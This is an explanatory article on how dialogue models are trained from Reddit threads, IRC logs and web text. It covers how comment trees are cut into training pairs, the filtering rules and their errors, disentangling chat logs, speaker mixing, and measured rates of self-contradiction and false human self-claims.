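# Training dialogue models on forum comments and web text: how the data is made and what noise it carries

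## Why comments and web pages stand in for conversation

A dialogue model is a language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained to produce the next turn of a conversation. A turn is what one speaker says before another takes over. Recorded conversations would be the obvious training material, but few are public and collecting more is expensive, so developers have relied on proxy corpora, which are bodies of text used in their place.

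Developers commonly use two substitutes for conversation. One is the comment thread, especially from Reddit, a website with more than 300,000 topical forums called subreddits, where registered users post links or questions and reply to one another. The other is the ordinary web page or article. It has one author and no replies, so developers must first recast it as dialogue, for example by having a model write an imagined reader's questions.

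### What a dialogue model learns

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the sequence, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that token's probability. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct next token.

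Dialogue models are usually trained on context-response pairs. The context holds the earlier turns, and the response is the message the model must predict. *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the format with two people who exchange greetings before one asks what the other thinks of the weather. The response is "It doesn't feel like February." Nobody has mentioned February before, and the remark makes sense only as an answer to the question about the weather. To predict such replies well, a model has to learn how responses relate to their context.

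Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, a description of a Microsoft model built on Reddit comments, write the probability of a whole reply as a product of token probabilities. Let the context be S = x₁, …, xₘ and the reply be T = xₘ₊₁, …, x_N. Then

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the context and the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose the context is "How are you?" and a model gives "I" a probability of 0.4, then "am" 0.5, then "fine" 0.3, and then the end of the message 0.5. The reply "I am fine" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

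Training increases this product for the replies in the corpus. Researchers track progress with perplexity, which is the product raised to the power −1/k for a reply of k tokens. In the example it is about 2.4, as if the model were choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower is better, and the minimum is one. Perplexity doesn't measure whether a reply is true, kind or even relevant. A reply counts as correct because it follows the context in the data, so the quality of a proxy corpus matters a great deal.

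Developers usually pretrain a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, pretrained several models on a dump of 1.7 billion Reddit conversations and then fine-tuned them on EmpatheticDialogues, a set of chats in which one paid worker describes an emotional experience and another responds. BERT, a general language model from Google, did not perform as well when they fine-tuned it on the chats without the Reddit stage. Human raters did not find the models trained only on internet conversation very empathetic.

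### How little recorded conversation there is

Switchboard, a classic corpus of recorded talk, shows how much money and labour it takes to collect real conversation. Texas Instruments collected it in 1990 and 1991 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) describes how a computer-driven operator took a call, dialled a second volunteer, proposed a topic and recorded each side on its own channel. No two people spoke together more than once. The corpus contains about 2,400 conversations among 543 speakers, or some 260 hours. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD* manual, court reporters typed most of the transcripts, other people checked each one twice, and the text runs to about 3 million words.

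Crowdsourcing is the cheaper way to collect conversations. For EmpatheticDialogues, 810 US workers typed 24,850 conversations, averaging 4.31 utterances each. Huryn, Hutsell and Choi (2022) point out in *Generation of Large-scale Multi-turn Dialogues from Reddit* that even crowdsourcing takes careful setup, constant monitoring of the workers and substantial fees. Data for systems that book restaurants or trains takes even more work, because annotators have to label every turn with its meaning in that domain. MultiWOZ, a large dataset of this type, has 115,424 turns.

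Set beside these, the forum data is of another order. Henderson and colleagues counted 3,680,746,776 Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018.

| Corpus | How people made it | Conversations | Turns or words | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Strangers talked by telephone | About 2,400 | About 3 million words | Godfrey and Holliman; Linguistic Data Consortium |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Paid workers typed chats about feelings | 24,850 | 107,104 turns | Huryn and colleagues |
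| Wizard of Wikipedia | Paid workers typed chats about an article's topic | 22,311 | 201,999 turns | Huryn and colleagues |
| Reddit, 2015–2018 | Users posted public comments | 256 million threads | 3.68 billion comments | Henderson and colleagues |

That is roughly 34,000 Reddit comments for every turn in EmpatheticDialogues. Henderson and colleagues dropped deleted text and kept a message and its reply only if each had between 9 and 128 characters. This left 727 million context-response pairs, still almost 7,000 for every EmpatheticDialogues turn.

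The shortage of conversational data is now more acute for full-duplex speech models than for written chat. These models listen and speak at the same time, so they need recordings with each speaker on a separate track. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) puts the public total at about 5,000 hours. Each hour requires two people, two-channel equipment, precise timestamps, annotation and privacy compliance. The survey's table of corpora omits *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025), which reports 4,065 hours of face-to-face interaction that Meta and its contractors filmed with 4,284 participants. Including it would nearly double the total, though the total would still be small.

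Developers of these models have used the same kinds of substitute as their predecessors. According to *MultiTalk* (2026), recent systems modelled on Moshi, a speech model from the laboratory Kyutai, rely on private recordings or on dialogue read out by speech synthesis. *CharDuplex* (2026) describes a training corpus with about 530,000 hours of speech, made by splitting continuous text into alternating user and assistant turns and giving each side a synthetic voice. Continuous prose thus supplied about a hundred times as many hours of speech as all the public recordings in the survey.

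*DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, 2026) took 282,634 hours of two-person English conversation from public podcast feeds and used a model to separate the voices. The clips average a little over a minute and came from only about 2% of the available English feeds. At Switchboard's rate of some 12,500 words an hour, the collection would contain around 3.5 billion words, about twice as many as DialoGPT's training text. Recorded talk is therefore scarce more in the form that developers want (private, two-sided and cleanly separated) than in absolute terms. Podcast speakers also talk for an audience, so their conversation is a kind of proxy too, though a closer one than a comment thread.

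### From Twitter to general assistants

For decades, programmers wrote the rules of conversational programs by hand. Alan Ritter and colleagues helped change that with data from Twitter. In 2010 they gathered 1.3 million conversations to identify the kinds of speech act in them, and in 2011 they used such data to generate replies. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) credits the 2011 work with the framework that later systems followed, in which a program learns to respond from examples, with no hand-coded knowledge of language or topic.

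In *Conversational Contextual Cues*, Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues (2016) moved to Reddit partly because, unlike Twitter, it did not limit the length of messages. They extracted 2.1 billion comments and trained a network to rank candidate replies by learning to distinguish each real reply from a random one. Earlier turns in the conversation affect the ranking. In one of their examples, someone asks, "Are you going to watch the bulls?" If the conversation began with a remark about living in a village, the network ranks a reply about visiting a farm higher. If it began with a mention of Chicago, home of the Bulls basketball team, a reply about watching on television ranks higher.

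DialoGPT followed in 2019 and generated its replies word by word. Microsoft's researchers took GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on web pages, and trained it further on 147 million Reddit exchanges totaling 1.8 billion words. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google's larger model, Meena, learned to predict each next token given up to seven earlier turns, using 867 million context-response pairs (40 billion words) from public social media. Facebook pretrained Blender, also from 2020, on Reddit and then fine-tuned it on small crowdsourced datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues. Google pretrained LaMDA (2022) on a mix of public dialogue and ordinary web text.

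After that, developers moved from specialised dialogue models to general assistants, which they pretrain on text of every sort and then fine-tune to answer users. The training data still included forum text. Meta's first LLaMA model (2023) was pretrained partly on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and in 2024 both Google and OpenAI signed agreements for access to Reddit's posts. The earlier dialogue models are far behind current assistants, but they remain the best evidence on proxy corpora because their makers relied almost entirely on such corpora in the dialogue stage of training and described how they prepared them.

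### The assumption behind the substitution

All this work assumes that a public reply to a comment, or a sentence in an article, resembles a turn in conversation closely enough for a model to learn conversation from it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assumed that Reddit discussion chains would let DialoGPT capture how a reply depends on what came before it in the conversation.

Forum comments differ from spoken conversation, as a phone call in Switchboard shows. Two callers discuss air quality. One describes the haze over Dallas in broken-off phrases, while the other says "Uh-huh" and later a "Surely" that overlaps with the first caller's next words. When a remark about smog alerts causes confusion, they clear it up within seconds with a question and a correction. A Reddit user instead writes a complete message alone, perhaps hours later, for anyone who happens to read it. The thread often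 starts from a link to a web page, as Yoshino and colleagues note, so part of what people are discussing lies outside the thread. An article is even less like conversation because its writer isn't replying to anyone.

The audience also affects what people write. Rashkin and colleagues avoided social media when they built EmpatheticDialogues, citing research showing that people choose different subjects when they write for a large and uncertain public, and that they share their more intense and negative feelings through private channels. If so, more Reddit data would not supply the missing conversations, because they take place elsewhere.

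Yet the assumption has some support, because Reddit replies evidently do depend on the messages they answer. Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model could pick the true reply to a Reddit message out of 100 candidates, the other 99 being random. Guessing would succeed 1% of the time. Their best model, which saw only the immediately preceding message, succeeded 61.3% of the time. On film and television subtitles, where consecutive lines may come from the same speaker or from different scenes, the same type of model reached only 30.6%. The test cannot show that the dependence is conversational, though. The highest score, 84.2%, was on questions and answers from Amazon product pages, which few people would consider a model of good conversation.

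Meena provides stronger evidence because people chatted with it. Judges marked whether each of its replies made sense and whether it was specific to the context. The average of the two rates was 72%, or 79% with extra filtering and tuning, while humans scored 86%. DialoGPT scored 48% on the same measure, although it had come close to human quality in its original evaluation. That evaluation compared its single replies to Reddit messages with those of Reddit users, so it could show that the model had learned to reply like a Reddit user, but not that it had learned to converse. Meena's result shows that a model can learn to make sense over many turns from social media alone, though the two criteria don't cover tact, honesty or patience.

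### Two meanings of "misaligned"

People who complain that forum data is "misaligned" may mean that a reply does not make sense as an answer to the context stored with it. "Mismatched reply" is a clearer name for this. They may instead be using the word as it is used in AI safety, to describe a system, or its output, that conflicts with what people want from it, as a simple insult does.

Judges sometimes preferred DialoGPT's replies to those of real Reddit users. Zhang and colleagues suspected that many of the human replies were erratic or depended on internet jokes that the judges did not know. A reply that depends on such a joke looks mismatched to an outsider, even if it made sense in its subreddit. The model also occasionally produced toxic output, so the team withheld the code that generates replies.

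Offensiveness and irrelevance are separate faults in a reply. Suppose someone writes that they have failed an exam. "You were always too stupid to pass" fits the context, but no one would want an assistant to say it. "Congratulations on the wedding!" is friendly but makes no sense. A filter for offensive language would remove only the first reply, and a relevance check would remove only the second. Meena's developers removed messages that met any of seven criteria, one of which was that a commercial classifier judged the text unsafe or offensive. Only one of the seven compared a message with the one it answered, and it was meant to remove near-copies. A polite but irrelevant reply could therefore enter the training data, where it would count as a correct answer in the formula for reply probability.

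## Cutting comment trees into training dialogues

Reddit stores a discussion as a comment tree, with a post at the root and each comment attached to the message it answers. A training dialogue is a single sequence of turns, so developers cut the tree into paths, in which each message after the first replies to the one before it.

The conversion program groups the comments by thread and rebuilds each tree from the reply links. It then chooses paths through the tree, throws out unwanted messages, shortens long ones, and writes what remains as context-response pairs. The developers' choices in these steps determine which replies a model learns from and how often it sees them. The script by Henderson and colleagues spreads the job over 409 cloud workers and turns 3.7 billion comments into training data in about an hour and forty minutes.

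### One small tree

An example thread has six messages. The post, R, asks why a bicycle chain keeps slipping. Comments A and B reply to R. A asks how old the chain is, and B recommends a repair shop. Comments C and D reply to A. C says the chain is six years old, and D objects that mileage matters more than age. The last comment, E, replies to C and advises replacing the chain.

For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues cut each tree into paths from the root to every leaf, a leaf being a comment that nobody answered. The leaves here are B, D and E, so the paths are R–B, R–A–D and R–A–C–E. The model is trained to predict each reply on a path, called a target, from all the messages before it. R–B therefore has one target, R–A–D has two, and R–A–C–E has three. The thread's five comments yield six targets because A lies on two paths, so the model trains on it twice.

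The alternative, used by Al-Rfou and colleagues, is to start from each comment and walk up the tree to the root. The comment becomes the response and its ancestors become the context, so each comment supplies exactly one example.

| Reply to predict | Context | Times used with root-to-leaf paths | Times used with one example per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | 2 | 1 |
| B | R | 1 | 1 |
| C | R, A | 1 | 1 |
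| D | R, A | 1 | 1 |
| E | R, A, C | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 5 |

More generally, let ℓ(v) be the number of leaves at or below comment v. Root-to-leaf cutting gives

$$\text{targets} = \sum_{v \neq \text{root}} \ell(v)$$

while the other method gives one target per comment. The difference is small in the bicycle thread and can be very large in a popular one. A comment with 200 unanswered replies beneath it would be a target 200 times, always with the same context, and B would still be a target once. Zhang and colleagues describe no correction for this. The extra weight may even help if comments that draw many replies are good ways to keep a conversation going, but a comment that starts a quarrel gains weight in the same way.

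Training only on the last message of each path would avoid the double count, but the model would never be trained to write A or C. Another option is to keep one path per thread. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report in *Dolma*, a paper about an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, that the developers of Meta's OPT model kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread. That rule cut the Reddit data by 66%. In the bicycle thread, it would keep A, C and E and drop B and D.

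For Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues treated any path along a tree as a conversation and each turn on it as a response to the turns before it. If a path may start anywhere, E can appear with C alone as context, with A and C, or with R, A and C. The bicycle thread would then give nine distinct pairs instead of five. They do not make clear whether they counted all of these.

Datasets also differ in what they place at the root of the tree. Al-Rfou and colleagues used the post's title, so a top-level comment has something to answer. The script by Henderson and colleagues reads only the comments. A top-level comment can therefore be context for the replies below it, but it has no context of its own, so it is never the response in an example.

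Before training, developers set some examples aside for testing. Because paths overlap, the same exchange can easily end up in both the training and test sets. If R–A–D went into the training set and R–A–C–E into the test set, the model would already have trained on A as the answer to R. Henderson and colleagues prevent this by assigning each whole thread to one set, and Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) do the same in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the paper on Facebook's Blender.

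### How much the pipelines kept

| Pipeline | Comments at the start | Training data at the end | Context for each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Rfou and colleagues | 2.1 billion | 550 million pairs | All earlier messages on the path |
| Henderson and colleagues | 3.68 billion | 727 million pairs | The message answered, plus older ones cut to 128 characters each |
| DialoGPT | – | 147,116,725 instances, 1.8 billion words | The path from the root, at most 200 words including the reply |
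| Meena | – | 867 million pairs, 40 billion words | Up to 7 turns, at most 128 tokens in total |
| Blender | – | 1.5 billion examples, 56.8 billion reply tokens | The thread above the reply, at most 128 tokens in total |

Al-Rfou and colleagues kept about 26% of their comments as examples and Henderson and colleagues about 20%, but they discarded the rest for different reasons. Al-Rfou and colleagues skipped posts with more than 1,000 comments to save computation. They also wanted their network to learn something about each writer, so they kept only replies by the 400,000 most frequent contributors, each of whom had written at least 922 comments. Henderson and colleagues did not filter by author, but they required both the reply and the message it answers to be short.

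The totals in the table are not all counts of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues define a DialoGPT instance as a path with several turns, but 1.8 billion words over 147 million instances is only about 12 words each. That is too few for a whole path, since the human replies in their two test sets average 13 and 19 words. Perhaps the word count covers only the replies, or an instance is a single pair. Either way, the totals alone don't show that Blender had ten times as many conversations as DialoGPT.

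The length limits allow little text. Meena's context can hold seven turns, but they must fit in 128 tokens, or about 18 tokens each. At the ratio of tokens to words in Meena's data, that is roughly 84 words in total. Blender's average reply is about 38 tokens long, so three or four average comments fill its context, and the program truncates anything longer. Henderson and colleagues' limit is 128 characters, a little over twenty words. A model trained under these limits practices answering the last few remarks but gets almost no practice recalling what someone said twenty turns ago.

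### Cleaning by rule

Developers clean billions of comments with rules that a computer can check quickly. The table lists what each pipeline removes.

| Reason for removal | DialoGPT | Meena | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Context and reply exceed 200 words together | Fewer than 2 or more than 128 tokens | Fewer than 5 characters, more than 128 tokens, or more than 2,048 characters without a space |
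| Web link | In the context or the reply | In the message | In the message |
| Probably not English prose | Reply has none of the 50 most frequent English words | Less than 70% of the characters are letters | Comes from a known non-English subreddit, or starts with a character outside the basic English set |
| Repetition | Reply repeats a word or phrase at least three words running | Text occurs more than 100 times, or largely copies the message it answers | – |
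| Blandness | 90% of the reply's three-word sequences occur more than 1,000 times in the data | – | – |
| Markup | Reply contains square brackets or similar marks | – | – |
| Automated author | – | Username contains "bot" | Author is a known bot |
| Deleted text | – | – | Reddit marks the comment as removed or deleted |
| Offensive language | Reply matches a blocklist, or the subreddit is a likely source | A commercial classifier flags the message | – |
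| Position in the tree | – | – | More than 7 levels deep |

Each rule only approximates what the developers want, so it misclassifies some messages. Meena's username rule would remove messages from a user named "botanist". DialoGPT's test for English would remove "Congratulations, mate!", which contains none of the most frequent words. All three pipelines remove messages with web links, which are often spam but are also how forum users cite evidence. As a result, none of these models could learn from answers to factual questions that linked to a source.

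The details of a filter affect which common replies stay in the training data. Al-Rfou and colleagues counted the most frequent Reddit comments of 2014. "Thanks!" appeared 52,259 times, "Yes." 50,923 times and "I don't get it." 6,422 times. Blender's five-character minimum removes "Yes." but keeps the other two. The nine-character minimum used by Henderson and colleagues also removes "Thanks!". Meena's limit on repeated text would remove all three from a collection like this one.

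Developers remove messages such as "Yes." because a model that sees enough of them learns to give bland replies that fit almost any context. Zhang and colleagues say they filtered out bland replies aggressively, although these made up only about 1% of their data. But "Yes." is also a good answer to many questions, and people say it often, so a corpus without it has fewer bland replies than real conversation does.

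A comment can pass every rule and still be a poor training example. Roller and colleagues write that their Reddit data still has a lot of noise after filtering, and that it consists of group discussions rather than the two-person conversations they wanted. None of the rules in the table test whether a reply answers its context. Later developers used learned filters to check this.

Qin, Galley and colleagues (2019), in *Conversing by Reading*, relied more on choosing good sources. They picked 178 relatively safe subreddits by hand, along with 226 web domains, and kept threads that start from a page on one of those domains. The model receives the page's text along with the conversation, so it has some of the background that a comment tree leaves out. They also dropped short turns, redacted turns and turns that quote earlier ones. This produced 2.8 million conversation instances, a tiny set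 by Reddit's standards. They say they could easily have made it much bigger but preferred to keep out spam and abuse.

### The cost of deleting a comment

Removing a message from the middle of a tree leaves its replies without the message they responded to. If a program deleted A because it contained a web link and attached C to R, the dialogue would pair a question about why the chain slips with a mismatched reply about the chain's age.

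Meena's and Blender's developers avoided this by deleting a faulty comment together with everything below it. In the bicycle thread, the link in A removes four of the five comments (A, C, D and E), leaving only B. DialoGPT's rule has the same effect here, since it rejects any example with a link in the context or the reply.

The loss falls most heavily on long exchanges. Suppose that each comment has a probability q of breaking some rule, independently of the others, and that the post itself is acceptable. A comment d levels below the post survives only if it and every comment above it pass, so

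$$P(\text{survives}) = (1-q)^d$$

If q is 0.2, then 80% of the comments directly under a post survive, 51% of those at the third level, and 21% at the seventh. Real faults cluster in certain threads, so the true figures would differ, but deep comments will still tend to survive less often, and they are the ones that show how a conversation develops over many turns.

Henderson and colleagues' method discards fewer examples because their script checks only the reply and the message directly above it. The script leaves out the post, so the bicycle thread yields only three examples, with C, D and E as the replies. If A were too long, the script would drop the examples for C and D, which answer A. It would keep the example for E, which answers C, and use the first part of A as older context. Deleting everything below A would lose all three examples. In the simple model above, only the reply and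 the message above it have to pass, so a reply's chance of being kept is 64% at every level from the second down. However, the older context may contain text that the same rules would reject in a reply.

### Chat without reply links

Reddit comments can be converted into dialogues because Reddit links each reply to the comment it answers. Many chat systems do not record these links. In Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old system of public chat rooms, messages from several simultaneous conversations appear in one stream in order of arrival. Researchers call the task of separating these conversations disentanglement.

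*A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a help channel for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. One user asks whether a related system includes a certain program. A minute later, another asks for a tool to shrink photographs. A third user answers both in the same minute, and the first user then helps with the photographs. Anyone reading the messages as a single dialogue would find half the answers confusing.

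The simplest approach is to assume that each message replies to the one before it. Kummerfeld and colleagues tried this on 5,000 hand-labelled messages, and only 36% of the links were correct. In a training set made this way, most replies would be paired with the wrong message.

*The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (Lowe, Pow and colleagues, 2015) used a better clue, the name that people in the channel usually type when they answer someone. A program can use these names to match up pairs of users and extract their exchanges. With further rules about timing, this method produced some 930,000 two-person conversations. Hundreds of papers later used or cited the corpus, although there was no labelled data to check the conversations against.

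In Kummerfeld and colleagues' study, five annotators with a background in computer science linked each message to the message or messages it answered. Messages connected by these links count as one conversation. The annotators labelled 77,563 messages in about 240 hours and spent another 15 hours resolving disagreements. Kummerfeld and colleagues then ran Lowe and colleagues' method on the same stretches of chat and compared the results.

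Only 10.8% of the extracted conversations were exactly right. Another 9% stopped too early but were correct up to that point. Counting these, 20% were usable, because the standard test on this corpus uses only the opening part of each conversation. The rest were faulty. As shares of all conversations, 58% lacked messages that belonged to them, 3% contained messages from other conversations, and 19% had both faults. In 47% of cases the first message was not the true start, so the question under discussion was often missing.

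The labels also show where the rules went wrong. Only about 48% of messages name a recipient. For the others, the method assumes that if all of a user's messages that name a recipient belong to one conversation, the user's remaining messages do too, which held 52% of the time. It also assumes that two people rarely answer the same opening question, but 38% of the openings that got any response got more than one. Kummerfeld and colleagues inspected 20 extracted conversations that lasted more than a day, and all 20 were clearly wrong.

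They then trained their own program to predict reply links, ran it over the full logs, and compared the new collection with the old one as training data for models that pick the right reply from a list. Tested on the new conversations, the stronger model ranked the true reply first 74% of the time after training on the new data and 67% after training on the old, even though the old set had nine times as many conversations. Tested on the old conversations, it scored 72% after training on the old data and 53% after training on the new. Each version did best on the kind of data it had trained on, so this comparison mainly shows that the two collections differ. The hand labels are better evidence that the new collection is more accurate, though only about 35% of its conversations were exactly right.

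The task is difficult partly because even people disagree about which messages belong to the same conversation. When Kummerfeld and colleagues compared their annotators' conversations on the test messages, the score for exact matches was 49.5 out of 100. One disputed link can merge two conversations or split one, and some messages could be replies to either of two others.

A comment tree avoids nearly all of this work because each writer attaches the comment to a particular message. But it allows only one such link per comment, and a comment may answer several people at once. In the photograph example, the user who asked for help replies to three suggestions with a single message. Such replies are rare in the labelled Ubuntu data. *Findings on Conversation Disentanglement* (2021) reports that messages there have 1.03 or 1.04 parents on average, a parent being a message that another one answers.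 A single link per message would therefore capture almost all the reply structure of that channel. The figure for Reddit could be higher or lower because, as Kummerfeld and colleagues warn, people write differently when a site shows them threads.

### Threads or single comments

Preserving reply structure makes sense for a model built only to reply, but it may not help when pretraining a general language model. Soldaini and colleagues tested whether it does while deciding how to include Reddit in Dolma.

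They compared three formats. In the first, every post and comment is a separate document with no sign of what it answers, so the bicycle thread becomes six documents. The second keeps the post separate and joins comments into dialogues up to a maximum depth, such as A–C–E. The third puts the whole thread into one document and indents each comment by its level, like code. Each comment appears once, so A is no longer double counted. But the comments still have to be put in some order, and if the branch through C comes first, the model predicts D right after E, although D answers A.

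For each format, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on up to 150 billion tokens. They tracked its results on standard tests, mostly multiple choice, of school science, everyday physical knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The model trained on separate comments did better than the models trained on either kind of thread. The paper shows the scores only as curves over training, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

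Soldaini and colleagues suggest that the artificial formatting of threads harms training, perhaps by introducing short and repeated comments. They did not test this and left better formats to future work. The repetition could arise as it does in DialoGPT's paths, where a comment appears once for each branch below it. If so, a format that removed the repeats while keeping the replies might do better.

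The experiment has limited implications for dialogue because none of its tests involves holding a conversation. A model could improve at school science while getting worse at answering people. The models were also small, and Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that choices made at that size may not suit larger models.

Their decision to treat each comment separately nevertheless changed what Dolma takes from Reddit, because a program can then discard short comments without breaking a chain of replies. Dolma drops all comments under 500 characters. It also drops those with fewer than three net votes, partly because low scores are more common deep inside a thread. Soldaini and colleagues adapted this filter from the one by Henderson and colleagues, who accept nothing over 128 characters, so no comment can satisfy both length rules. A model pretrained on Dolma's Reddit data is trained on the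 site's longer comments and has to learn from other data how one person answers another.

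## Reducing many authors to two speakers

A path through a comment tree can have a different author at every turn, but a dialogue model in use alternates turns with one person. Developers who train on these paths without marking who wrote each message treat many authors as two speakers.

Suppose Ana posts that she hates night shifts. Ben replies that he is a nurse and sleeps well with blackout curtains. Carl answers Ben that nights are the best shifts because the managers are at home, and Dina answers Carl that she drives a lorry and would never choose nights. None of them has contradicted themselves. But if the thread is read as a two-person chat, Ana and Carl become one speaker, who hates night shifts and then calls them the best, and Ben and Dina become the other, who claims to be a nurse and then a lorry driver. Training on Dina's message raises the probability of "I drive a lorry" after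 the same speaker has said "I'm a nurse".

The reply formula for context S and reply T shows what goes wrong. Let a stand for any person who might write the reply. Then

$$p(T \mid S) = \sum_a p(a \mid S)\, p(T \mid S, a)$$

A model that isn't given the author can at best learn this average over possible authors. When it generates a reply, it in effect picks one of them at random, and it may pick another at its next turn. If ten jobs were equally common among the people who answer, and the model's earlier turns had no effect on its reply, it would name the same job in two turns only one time in ten. Real models do condition on earlier turns, and some paths really are exchanges between two people, but an unmarked path doesn't directly show whether it is one of these. *Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling* (Boyd, Puri and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual result as a chatbot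 with either an inconsistent personality or the average personality of all users.

### How often models contradict themselves

The clearest counts come from *PLATO-XL* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a dialogue model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers had four English models talk to themselves for five rounds, starting from a random topic. Three crowd workers then judged whether each reply in 50 conversations per model conflicted with the context or with itself, and the majority decided.

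| Model | Parameters | Dialogue training | Replies judged inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 345 million | Reddit | 50.8% |
| Blender | 2.7 billion | Reddit, then crowdsourced chats | 8.4% |
| PLATO-2 | 1.6 billion | Reddit, then crowdsourced chats | 6.8% |
| PLATO-XL | 11 billion | Reddit, with a label for each author | 2.4% |

DialoGPT's rate is very high, but the category includes failures of logic within a single reply as well as changes of job or opinion, so the table does not show how many of the conflicts came from mixing authors. Blender and PLATO-2 are also larger than DialoGPT and had further training on chats between two real people, and either difference could explain their lower rates. All the rates are multiples of 1/250, which suggests that the workers judged 250 replies per model. PLATO-XL's 2.4% would then be six replies and PLATO-2's 6.8% seventeen.

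### Claims that no machine can truthfully make

Forum users often mention their bodies, families and pasts, and a model trained to predict their replies learns to do the same. The model's claims about itself can be consistent and still false, as when it describes itself as a nurse in every turn.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such replies are. They sampled about 100 two-turn excerpts from each of nine sources and asked US crowd workers to imagine that a machine had given the second turn. Some workers imagined a futuristic humanoid robot, and others a chatbot from 2027. They rated on a five-point scale whether the machine could truthfully say the reply. A reply counted as possible if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3. After discarding careless surveys, Gros and colleagues had 355 left from 286 people, which gave about four ratings for each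 reply.

| Source of the replies | Judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ (booking restaurants and trains) | Almost none |
| EmpatheticDialogues (the listener's turns) | About 10% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (the informed speaker's turns) | About 14% |
| Reddit (100 very active subreddits) | About 20% |
| Multi-Session Chat (crowd workers playing characters) | About 30% |
| Blender's own replies to people | About a third |
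| PersonaChat character descriptions | About half |

PersonaChat is a set of crowdsourced chats in which each worker plays a character described in a few sentences, and Multi-Session Chat extends this over several sessions. Both had higher rates of false human claims than Reddit, so the problem is not limited to forums. Such claims occur in any text in which people talk about themselves, and instructions to play a character encourage them. Blender's fine-tuning data included these kinds of character chats, and its rate is closer to theirs than to Reddit's, though nobody tested whether the fine-tuning raised it.

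These figures are rough, since with 100 replies per source, sampling error alone is around seven percentage points either way at Reddit's rate. Many raters also struggled to justify their answers. Gros and colleagues read 215 explanations from people who had given a reply a middling or low score on at least one question. They found 80 unclear, and in another 25 the rater objected that a machine cannot have feelings or preferences. The kind of machine made little difference. With the booking dialogues left out, the humanoid robot averaged 3.62 for possibility and the chatbot 3.48.

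A filter could remove some of these replies, but it would also discard many others. One of the better classifiers that Gros and colleagues trained caught 84% of the impossible replies in its test set, but only 41% of the replies it flagged were impossible. About 19% of the test replies were impossible, so a filter with those error rates would discard nearly 40 of every 100 replies to remove 16 impossible ones. A blocklist for swearing would help even less, because profanity correlated only weakly with the ratings, and replies like "My daughter loves that pizza" contain nothing offensive.

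Telling a model in its prompt that it is an AI assistant helps only partly. Gros and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, such a prompt, followed by 40 human turns that had previously drawn poorly rated replies. The largest version still gave impossible replies about 17% of the time (90% confidence interval 8% to 25%), and versions with around a hundredth of its parameters did about as well. Developers now mostly set an assistant's role through fine-tuning.

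### Telling the model who is speaking

Several teams have tried to keep track of authors, by giving the model some information about a in the formula above.

Al-Rfou and colleagues gave each of 400,000 frequent Reddit contributors a user embedding, a list of 300 numbers that the network adjusts during training. The network receives the embedding of whoever wrote the reply, so the embedding comes to represent that person's interests, opinions and style. Their better network picked the true reply from 100 candidates 49.2% of the time when given only the message to be answered. Adding up to 25 earlier messages raised this to 55.5%, adding the reply author's embedding instead raised it to 60.5%, and adding both raised it to 63.5%.

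Knowing the author therefore helped the network more than knowing the conversation so far. But the task tests knowledge of a person's habits more than consistency. If an author writes mostly about football, the network can rule out a random comment about knitting without using the context. The network also gets an embedding only for the writer of the reply, so in the night-shift thread its input would not show that Ben and Dina are different people. The embeddings began to influence predictions only after more than 100 million examples. A new user's embedding starts as random numbers, which the system can refine as the conversation goes on.

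In *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018) represented each Reddit user by a persona, a set of up to 100 sentences from the user's comments that looked like self-description. Their program accepted only sentences that had between 4 and 20 words or punctuation marks, included "I" or "my", and contained a verb and at least one noun, pronoun or adjective. They built personas for 4.6 million users and trained a network to choose a reply based on the persona and the preceding comment.

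The strongest network picked the true reply from 100 candidates 69.1% of the time without a persona and 74.4% with one. Mazaré and colleagues also tried replacing the persona with random sentences. Sentences from anywhere in the data lowered the score to 66.9%, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. Random sentences by the same user, which need not describe the user, raised it to 73.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from having any sample of the author's writing, and selecting statements about the author added little.

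Personas have an advantage over embeddings because a developer can write them. When a network with the persona "I am a doctor" was asked what it does for a living, it chose a reply from a sleep and respiratory therapist, which is a different job but close enough to sound consistent. Mazaré and colleagues warn that extracted personas can be unreliable because a user may write contradictory statements and the extraction rules treat passing moods, such as "I am feeling happy today", as permanent traits.

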